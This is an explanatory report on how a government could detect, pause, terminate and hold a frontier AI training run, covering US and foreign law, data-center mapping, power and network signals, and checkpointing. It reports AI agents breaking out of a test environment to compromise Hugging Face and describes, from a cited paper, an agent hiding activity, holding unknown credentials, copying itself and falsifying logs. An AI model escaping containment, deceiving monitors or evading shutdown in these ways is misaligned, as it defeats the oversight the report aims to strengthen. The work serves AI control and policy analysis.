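# How a government could stop a frontier AI training run in practice

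## What a stop order would have to achieve

Frontier AI models are among the most capable of their day. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them through training runs, which are computations that use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A stop order is a binding government instruction to halt a training run, the use of a model that an earlier run produced, or both.

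Congress began to take up the idea of a stop order in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions by itself) that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The executive branch had already improvised something close to a stop order in June, an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take two released models offline. That directive dealt with access to finished models, and no comparable order against a training run is on the public record.

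### What there is to stop

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training is the process of finding good values for these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the software feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the data slightly better. In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The arithmetic is done on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

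Hardware fails often at this scale, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and the other data needed to resume training. If the machines shut down, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint and can resume later, in the same building or any other with enough suitable chips. A checkpoint is also a usable model. If a run stops four-fifths of the way through, the developer still has a model that is worse than the intended one but possibly better than anything on sale.

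Inference is running a model to get outputs. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that inference takes far less computing than training, so the places that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it. Much inference serves customers, but some is internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company. Internal deployment can start before the public has access and continue after the public has lost it.

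One company rarely controls all of these activities. Some developers own the sites where they train. Others rent capacity from a cloud provider (the largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers), or lease a building and install their own servers. On a single campus, one company may own the buildings, another may own the accelerators, and a third may carry out the training run, while a utility or the site's own generators supply the power. If an order names only the developer, the other companies can wait for instructions before acting.

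### Four aims

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The practical question is what they would shut off, because "stop" can mean at least four different aims.

An official may want to pause a run, which means halting the computation and saving its state so that the developer can resume it later. A pause allows time, for example, for outside evaluators to test the latest checkpoint, but it leaves the developer's machines idle and delays its product.

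Pausing and terminating a run both halt the computation, but termination is permanent. If a copy of a checkpoint survives and nobody monitors it, the developer could resume training, so the run has only been paused. Deleting every copy would prevent this, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the model could do. H.R. 9917 would instead require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the logged measurements of how the system behaved.

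Stopping a training run and ending the use of a finished model are separate tasks because they involve separate computations. After a run is halted, the developer's staff and agents could still use an older model. An order that pauses a run without mentioning use would also let the developer internally use the run's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

The last aim is a hold, which keeps a stopped run or a withdrawn model from starting again. Unlike the other three aims, which an official can achieve on a particular day, a hold requires someone to keep checking for restarts as long as the order lasts.

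### From knowing to checking

Whatever its aim, a stop order requires five steps. First, officials must know that the run exists, where it is, who controls it and why it warrants stopping. Second, they must serve the order on people able to carry it out, which is difficult because a company's lawyers can accept the document but only engineers with the right access can pause a job across thousands of servers. Third, someone must stop the run by issuing a command, cutting off an account, entering a building or using cruder means. Fourth, someone must secure the checkpoints and weights. Fifth, the government must check that the computation has stopped and does not resume.

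Detection, the first step, depends heavily on the company that would receive the order. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that detection relies on pre-release evaluations and monitoring by developers, with little outside validation. It adds that published safety frameworks do not yet agree on when to escalate a risk. An official could therefore have accurate information about a run and still have no agreed threshold to cite.

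In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme available for the acting step, a set of six responses to an AI system that has escaped human control. They order the responses by precision and cost, with cutting grid power last.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
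| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; canceling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or does not answer, or the system has compromised it; a court order takes time |
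| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the operator of the shared data center | Many private parties must cooperate, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers fit badly or lack any test |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent finds computing abroad |

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems cannot be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers.

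The Brown paper concerns models in use, so the ladder applies only partly to training. In the paper's worked example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space, where the agent breaks into hundreds of organizations and feeds the firm falsified logs. The model-shutdown rung fails because the original developer has no control over that copy. A training run on tens of thousands of accelerators, by contrast, needs one or a few very large sites while it is under way and could not move to a rented rack. Its checkpoints could, and the model could be used there, but it could not be trained further at that scale.

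The more awkward difference is motive. Colgan and colleagues assume that the operator has lost control of the system, and they treat an unwilling developer as one of several reasons the upper rungs might fail. A developer facing a stop order against a training run may be in full control and want to continue. Detection, disconnection and shutdown by the developer are then acts of compliance rather than emergency measures, and how far down the ladder officials have to go depends mostly on whether the company obeys. If private firms do not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with a power cut as a weak backstop.

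### A test case

Means of stopping are easier to compare when they all face the same run. The one that follows is hypothetical.

A developer is conducting one training run on 100,000 accelerators, split evenly between two campuses. Each campus draws about 70 MW, or 1.4 kW per accelerator including servers, networking and cooling. A cloud provider owns the first campus, which gets its power from the public grid. The developer leases the second, which has its own gas turbines. The company's internal agents, which write code and conduct experiments, run on its previous model. The government orders the company to stop both the training run and the agents within 24 hours.

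Even this simplified arrangement involves a developer, a cloud provider, a landlord, a utility and whoever operates the turbines. Only the developer can act on both campuses. The cloud provider could suspend its half of the run but not the leased half, and the utility cannot shut off the turbines. The internal agents may not depend on either campus.

### What US law offers in December 2026

An official who wanted to issue that order in December 2026 would find no statute written for it. Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that no AI-specific American instrument settles how to stop a running system. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, provides for voluntary early government access to new models, and the same section disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies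 signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary and contains no provision on halting a system. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but create no power to interrupt a model. Officials would therefore have to adapt general powers, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

Other countries have gone somewhat further, though mostly in other directions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, among them statutes, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation:

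- The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems have a stop button or similar procedure, but no public authority may press it.
- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence lets state agencies require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident.

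The remaining four, two of them Chinese, mainly stop a service or a particular use. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but this is a power over the model's availability on the market. Perez describes no binding measure directed at a training run. The commitments that do mention delaying development, such as the developers' own safety frameworks, have no legal force.

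Perez also asked whether past failures were due to a lack of authority or a lack of technical means, using 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm that two language models coded. In 632 of them a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional. Agentic systems showed the opposite pattern, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. This is weak evidence about training runs, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and Perez considers the coding of autonomy the least reliable part of the data.

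H.R. 9917 has the most ambitious title of the proposals, but it does not list stopping a training run among the actions the government could order. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action. The listed actions are stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. The bill is fairly thorough about what follows an order. The company must preserve weights and confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. A petition for reconsideration does not suspend the order. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, which is small relative to a frontier developer's revenue.

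The run in the test case would nonetheless fall outside it. The bill covers technology whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, which 100,000 accelerators would pass in about three weeks at an assumed $2 an hour each. But it applies only if the company also offers that technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training meets neither condition, nor does a finished model that the company keeps for itself. If "technology" means the individual model, even one that went on sale in the autumn would not be covered until the following January at the earliest.

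The bill's trigger is a further obstacle, because an incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and must involve something like ten deaths, $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, or loss of control. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill as introduced would therefore probably not have covered the breach, which happened only days earlier.

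The government could try two ways around this reading, but neither is certain to work. First, the department must update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment, and could try to widen them. Second, the list of actions is open-ended ("may include"), so a Secretary responding to an incident with a model on sale might try to order a halt to its successor's training, though the Secretary would have to defend that as proportionate to the incident. An order could more easily reach the agents in the test case. If the previous model is on sale and earns enough, a covered incident involving it would allow an order to stop its inference, and the text does not limit that to inference for customers.

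The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes much closer. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That means roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and need a fresh finding for each renewal. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. This amounts to a pause with a hold attached, since the summary mentions neither termination nor any duty to secure checkpoints. The section would also be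 the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which might rule out improvised measures like the June directive.

An order could still fail if it came too early in the run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Assuming each accelerator in the test case sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak of Nvidia's H100, the run performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and crosses the threshold after about 29 days. A developer who received an order in the second week could argue that no frontier model existed yet. This argument would not work for an RL run on top of a large pre-trained model, because the bill counts pre-training and later RL training together.

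California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping the training of a covered model. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act and a California report of November 2026 are newer proposals, and neither has legal force.

Neither House bill had moved far by early December. H.R. 9917 was in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted it passed before the session ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Energy and Commerce and also referred to the science committee. Trahan was rewriting it, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. A week after her revised outline of 19 November, there was still no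 bill text.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found several bills and drafts in circulation, including kill-switch requirements, but no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

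## Knowing where training runs are and when they are under way

An official who wants to stop a training run has to know where its accelerators are, which company is using them and what they are computing. The locations are largely public, because a large data center is a conspicuous building with a substation beside it and permits on file with the local government. Who is using the accelerators is often a commercial secret, though the companies on both sides of the contract know. Only the developer reliably knows what is running, and no federal rule requires it to tell anyone.

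### Mapping the sites

Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a free public database of many of the largest AI data centers, and its *Methodology* describes how it compiles the database. Leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. When a lead gives only a county, the researchers search satellite images of the area. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

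The cooling equipment also gives the size. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

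IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as power supplies and lighting. The number of accelerators is IT power divided by the power that one accelerator and its share of the server need. At Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

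The method fails when the researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips.

Permits fill some of these gaps. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators and for any gas turbines. The application may include blueprints, the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. However, permits describe only what is planned, and some local governments do not publish them. Generator capacity has also become a poorer guide to a site's size, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

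Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the following sites as the largest in November 2026:

| Site | IT power it can draw now |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW |

About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They give the power a site can draw, which may be more than it is using.

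On 3 December 2026, the sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent), up from about 15 percent when the database opened in late 2025. The missing sites include smaller ones, many foreign ones and most of those that opened before 2024. Commercial maps may be more complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions one from SemiAnalysis that companies can buy but the public cannot see.

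The test case is small by these standards. Its two campuses together draw 140 MW, or about 117 MW of IT power if cooling and other overheads add a fifth. The whole run would fit into a ninth of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI's map includes only sites with roughly 100 MW or more of IT power at full buildout. Neither campus reaches that level, so neither would be on the map unless its owner planned to expand it.

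### Matching sites to users

Ownership of the chips is fairly well known. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. A government could therefore reach the owners of most of it by contacting five companies.

However, knowing who owns a data center is little help in finding out who uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns both the chips and the laboratory. AI companies announce large contracts with hyperscalers, but which data center serves which contract is often secret. A single site can also serve several customers or run many jobs at once, so knowing a user's name is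 not enough to identify a training run. The quickest way to find the user is to ask the cloud provider, which knows whom it bills.

### What developers have to report

From October 2023 until January 2025, the US government had a way to learn of a training run in advance. An executive order by President Biden required developers to notify the government before training models with a very large amount of computing (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

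Even that order would have covered the test case only in part. The developer would have had to tell the government about the run if it planned to continue beyond about 29 days, when the run crosses 10²⁶ operations. But neither campus would have been reportable as a cluster, because that required a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center. The 50,000 accelerators on each campus, at a peak of 10¹⁵ each, reach half of that.

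In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the reporting duty into a regular survey. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. Quarterly reports would have revealed most long runs, but they could have been up to three months out of date when an official needed them. Both measures relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that allows the government to survey industry. A president could try to revive them without a new law as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

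The executive order of June 2026 applies after a model has been trained. The director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of its cyber capabilities (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Officials who receive such a model learn that a run has taken place, but they would not learn of a run still in progress or of a model that the company keeps for its own use.

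It is hard to say how this works in practice. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalized the framework in August, but the text was not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unreleased in mid-October and could not tell which models it covered. The text might ask for more than the order does, though participation would remain voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold so developers know whether they face review. Applying a computing threshold during training would let officials learn of runs earlier, but her proposal is about review before release.

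The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, has a similar gap in its knowledge. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff might hear about the next model in conversation, but the agreements cover model testing and do not create a register of training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release on a voluntary basis.

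State laws add little information about training runs. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins training a sufficiently large model, but does not require it to file anything when training starts. Large developers must publish a report when they release a model, and their incident reports are normally due within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California might learn from those summaries that a developer relies on internal agents like those in the test case, but the developer need not disclose where the agents run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centers on safety plans and incident reports.

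The European Union has the closest equivalent to the lapsed American duty. Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model for the EU market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The test case would pass that threshold after about three days. Once notified, the Commission would know about the model, but not necessarily where the developer was training it. American officials have no right to see the notice.

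### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development.

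Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require redactions, which METR may publicly question.

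OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their assignments differ in how much training they would see:

- METR will examine misaligned behavior in what OpenAI calls its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", with access to checkpoints and to records of the model's attempts at tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
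- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyze models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after training, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

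These assessors may well know that a run is in progress. One difficulty in learning of it from them is that their access to the company is limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

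The other difficulty is that the facts needed for a stop order are confidential. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. In METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Both companies promised independent assessment and public reporting, which is different from telling the government when a run begins. The scheme is also voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses. The same article mentions the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI laboratories. An agency with an open investigation can demand documents about a run, but a company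 can usually take weeks to produce them.

### Reading a run from outside

If nobody inside will talk, officials could try to infer what a site is computing from its electricity use and data traffic. In pre-training, all the accelerators work on the same step, exchange their results and wait for the slowest before starting the next, so their power use rises and falls together in a recognizable pattern. If a 70 MW campus drew half as much power during the waiting periods, its load would swing by 35 MW, and a fast enough meter at the substation would record it. Saving a checkpoint or replacing a failed machine can cause longer dips. Inference for the public draws power more smoothly because thousands of unrelated requests overlap, and the total follows customers' waking hours.

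A site's pattern of power use could hint that a training run is under way, but it would be poor proof. Sudden swings in power use strain generators and the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them with batteries or by giving waiting chips pointless calculations to do. Both measures hide the rhythm of training, even if the operator isn't trying to. A company can also run less urgent work at an inference site when demand is low, which evens out that site's power use too. RL training is even harder to recognize, because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks, which is inference. A campus in the middle of a large RL run might look from the substation like one that serves customers.

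Network traffic is also an imperfect sign of training. The heaviest traffic in a single-site run stays on cables inside the campus, where an outsider cannot measure it, and little needs to leave except the occasional checkpoint. A site that uses a lot of power and sends out little data is therefore more likely to be training than serving the public, but it could also be running internal agents.

A run that spans several sites changes both signs. The power swings at each site are smaller, and an observer would need readings from both campuses to notice that they coincide. In the test case, the utility has a meter at only one campus. Traffic between the sites becomes a new clue. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. If the campuses had to exchange that much every minute, they would need about 130 gigabits a second in each direction,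 which would be noticeable on a rented line. Some training methods let each site work alone for longer, and an exchange every hour would need only about 2 gigabits a second. Large cloud providers also have private fiber between their sites, and if the traffic were encrypted, an outside carrier could see only its volume.

Barnett suggests that governments could enlist internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but he thinks a competent adversary might defeat this. He worries more about training spread across many clusters, each too small to be monitored. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, capping the memory of unmonitored ones, or assigning intelligence agencies to look for such training. Ideally, he writes, monitors could tell training from inference without much intrusion. Where states do not trust the monitoring, he proposes giving inspectors full access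 to the workloads or powering the chips down in front of them.

### How ready the tools are

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded dozens of measures by technological readiness. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. "High" means that there are no technological hurdles, "medium" that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" that not even a functional prototype exists. The grades that concern detection are these:

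| Measure | Readiness | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Who received how many chips |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Whether the chips are still there |
| Periodic inspection of data centers | High | What hardware a building contains |
| Continuous monitoring of data centers by inspectors or cameras | High | Whether anyone moves or adds hardware |
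| Monitoring or restriction at the level of the data center | High | Roughly what kind of work is running |
| Monitoring or restriction through hardware features | Low | What each chip is doing |
| Monitoring or restriction through software | Low | Which programs are running |

The high grade for monitoring at the data center level covers several measures together, including kill switches on chips, limits on the connections between them, and the classification of workloads from external measurements. Cutting a cable poses no technological hurdle, but the grade seems too generous for classification alone because, for the reasons above, RL training is hard to tell from inference at a substation. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary best estimates.

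The low grade for location tracking is probably out of date. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates roughly where a chip is from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. This could show that a chip has left the country, which matters for smuggling and for a run that might resume abroad, but not what the chip is doing. Shipment records also have gaps. Barnett expects tracking new chips as they leave the factory to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and smuggled chips may have no records at all.

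A measure can also get a high grade when no one is carrying it out. Barnett and colleagues rate inspections, mandatory reporting of model capabilities and protected channels for whistleblowers as technologically ready, and the obstacles to the first two in the United States are legal and administrative. Inspectors need a right of entry, and someone has to hire and train them before they are needed.

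### The test case within a day

Officials who started in the morning with only the developer's name could probably find both campuses by the afternoon. News reports and property records would suggest candidate sites, and the utility could confirm that it supplies a 70 MW customer on the grid. The turbines at the leased campus should have an air-quality permit, though it might name only the landlord. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is operating, and officials could do the same if they had an aircraft.

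The cloud provider and the landlord could confirm the user's identity the same day, although either might ask for a subpoena first. Without their help, the government could only guess the number of accelerators. If its estimate of IT power were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a campus estimated to hold 50,000 accelerators could hold as few as about 36,000 or as many as 70,000, and a mistake about the type of chip could add to the error.

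Officials could also estimate the run's maximum size. If both campuses had operated for 60 days, their accelerators could have performed at most about 5 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. Officials could not establish a minimum, because the same chips might have spent those weeks on inference. They would need a minimum under the proposed FRONTIER Act, where an order depends on a model having passed 10²⁶ operations.

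The developer could settle all of this in an hour by showing its job records. If it refused, officials would have good reason to believe that it controlled about 100,000 busy accelerators at two known addresses. They would have no proof that the accelerators were training a model, and they could not confidently tell pre-training from RL training. They would know even less about where the internal agents were running. Because the search started from public traces, they also could not rule out a third site that had left none.

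## How a training run is paused, terminated and resumed

Once officials know where a run is and who controls it, halting the computation is technically one of the easier steps, because large runs already stop by accident many times a day. Halting is harder in RL training, which has more components than pre-training, and in runs that span more than one site.

### Accelerators in step

A pre-training run consists of hundreds of thousands of steps or more. The accelerators work in groups. Each group holds one complete copy of the model, split among its members because the model is too large for the memory of a single chip. A step goes as follows:

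1. Each group takes a different slice of the training data and computes the model's predictions.
2. It works backward from the errors to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of change in each weight that would reduce the error.
3. The groups exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
4. Every group applies the same update, so that all copies of the weights stay identical, and the next step begins.

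If one accelerator fails during the exchange, the others wait for its numbers. After a set time, the software marks the job as failed and the whole run stops. Someone who disabled a few servers could therefore halt a run on 100,000 accelerators, but only briefly, because the software would swap in spare servers and resume from the latest checkpoint.

### What a checkpoint contains

Most of a checkpoint is data kept by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. For every weight, the optimizer usually stores a running average of its recent gradients and a running average of their squares. At four bytes per number, a weight and its two averages take 12 bytes, so a model with one trillion weights has a 12 TB checkpoint. The checkpoint also includes much smaller items, such as the step number, the current position in the training data and the state of the random number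 generators.

A 12 TB checkpoint fits on one large data-center drive, so controlling the copies matters as much as halting the run. The weights alone take 1 or 2 TB in the compressed formats that developers use for inference. If the optimizer's averages were lost, the developer could still resume training from the weights and rebuild the averages along the way, with some instability at first.

Saving 12 TB in one minute requires storage that can write 200 GB a second. Meta's storage system for its Llama 3 models sustained about ten times that rate, 2 TB a second, in 2024. Many developers shorten the interruption further by copying the state into the servers' ordinary memory, then writing the copy to storage while training continues. For its Gemini models in 2023, Google used software that kept spare copies of the model's state in memory and, when hardware failed, recovered from an intact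 copy instead of reading one from storage. This works well when a few machines fail, but the copies in memory are lost if a whole site loses power.

### How often developers save

Frequent saving wastes time on saving, and infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. Let *T* be the time between saves, *δ* the time that one save takes, and *M* the average time between failures. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about:

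share lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as *T* grows and the second term rises. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006:

T = √(2δM)

In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every 186 minutes. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run would lose about 5 percent of its time to saving and another 5 percent to repeating lost work. Hardware caused most of the interruptions, and automation handled all but three without substantial intervention by engineers.

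Failures become more frequent as runs grow, because a failure in any one chip can stop all the others. If the accelerators in the test case failed as often as Meta's did, the run would halt about every 30 minutes, or nearly 50 times a day. The best interval between checkpoints would fall to about 8 minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would take a quarter of the time. If each restart also took ten minutes, a little over 40 percent of the time would remain for new work.

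This rough estimate is close to what Meta's engineers reported in early 2026 for clusters of around 100,000 GPUs. When every GPU had to be working at once, only 44 percent of the time went into effective training. Letting the other groups of GPUs continue when one group failed, and having the failed group catch up later, raised the figure to 80 percent. This technique also makes a run harder to stop from outside, because disabling some of the servers no longer halts the rest.

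### Pausing, killing or cutting the power

In an orderly pause, an engineer tells the job to stop at the end of the current step. The accelerators finish the step within seconds and save a checkpoint. The engineer confirms that the checkpoint is complete and releases the machines. If the job is killed instead, the scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers, ends every process at once without saving, and only the last complete checkpoint remains. A power loss has the same effect on the computation but also stops the storage, network and cooling.

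The three compare roughly as follows for pre-training in the test case. The figures assume that the run saves every 8 minutes and that idle machines draw a quarter of their normal power.

| | Orderly pause | Killed job | Sudden loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | A few minutes, mostly for saving | Seconds to a minute or two | Under a second, once any backup supply has failed |
| Work lost | None | About 4 minutes on average, 8 at most | The same, or more if the newest copies were only in memory |
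| Risk to equipment | Very low | Low | Some servers may not restart, and chips are briefly hot without coolant flow |
| Load on a 70 MW campus | Falls by about 50 MW, as slowly as the operator likes | Falls by about 50 MW within seconds | Falls by 70 MW at once |

A quick halt costs the developer little. Four minutes on 100,000 accelerators at the assumed price of $2 an hour each are worth about $13,000, while leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day. A developer would therefore have a weak case, at least for pre-training, if it objected to a stop order because a sudden halt would ruin the run. Its main objection would be to the cost of leaving the accelerators idle in the days that followed.

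However, the software that restarts a run after a hardware failure may treat a killed job as another failure and start it again within minutes. Whoever carries out the order has to disable automatic restarts first, or check afterward that no job has restarted.

The grid is a better reason to prefer an orderly pause. Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second, and when a large load vanishes, frequency and voltage rise until generators cut their output. In July 2024 a transmission line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. Grid operators had to bring the voltage back down, but there was no blackout. A 70 MW campus is about a twentieth of that and would cause local trouble at worst. A site the size of New Carlisle, with more than 1,000 MW of IT power, could cause wider trouble, so its operator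 should warn the utility before a halt. At the leased campus in the test case, the turbines may have no grid to absorb the surplus, so they would have to throttle back within seconds or shut down.

### Pausing, rolling back and terminating

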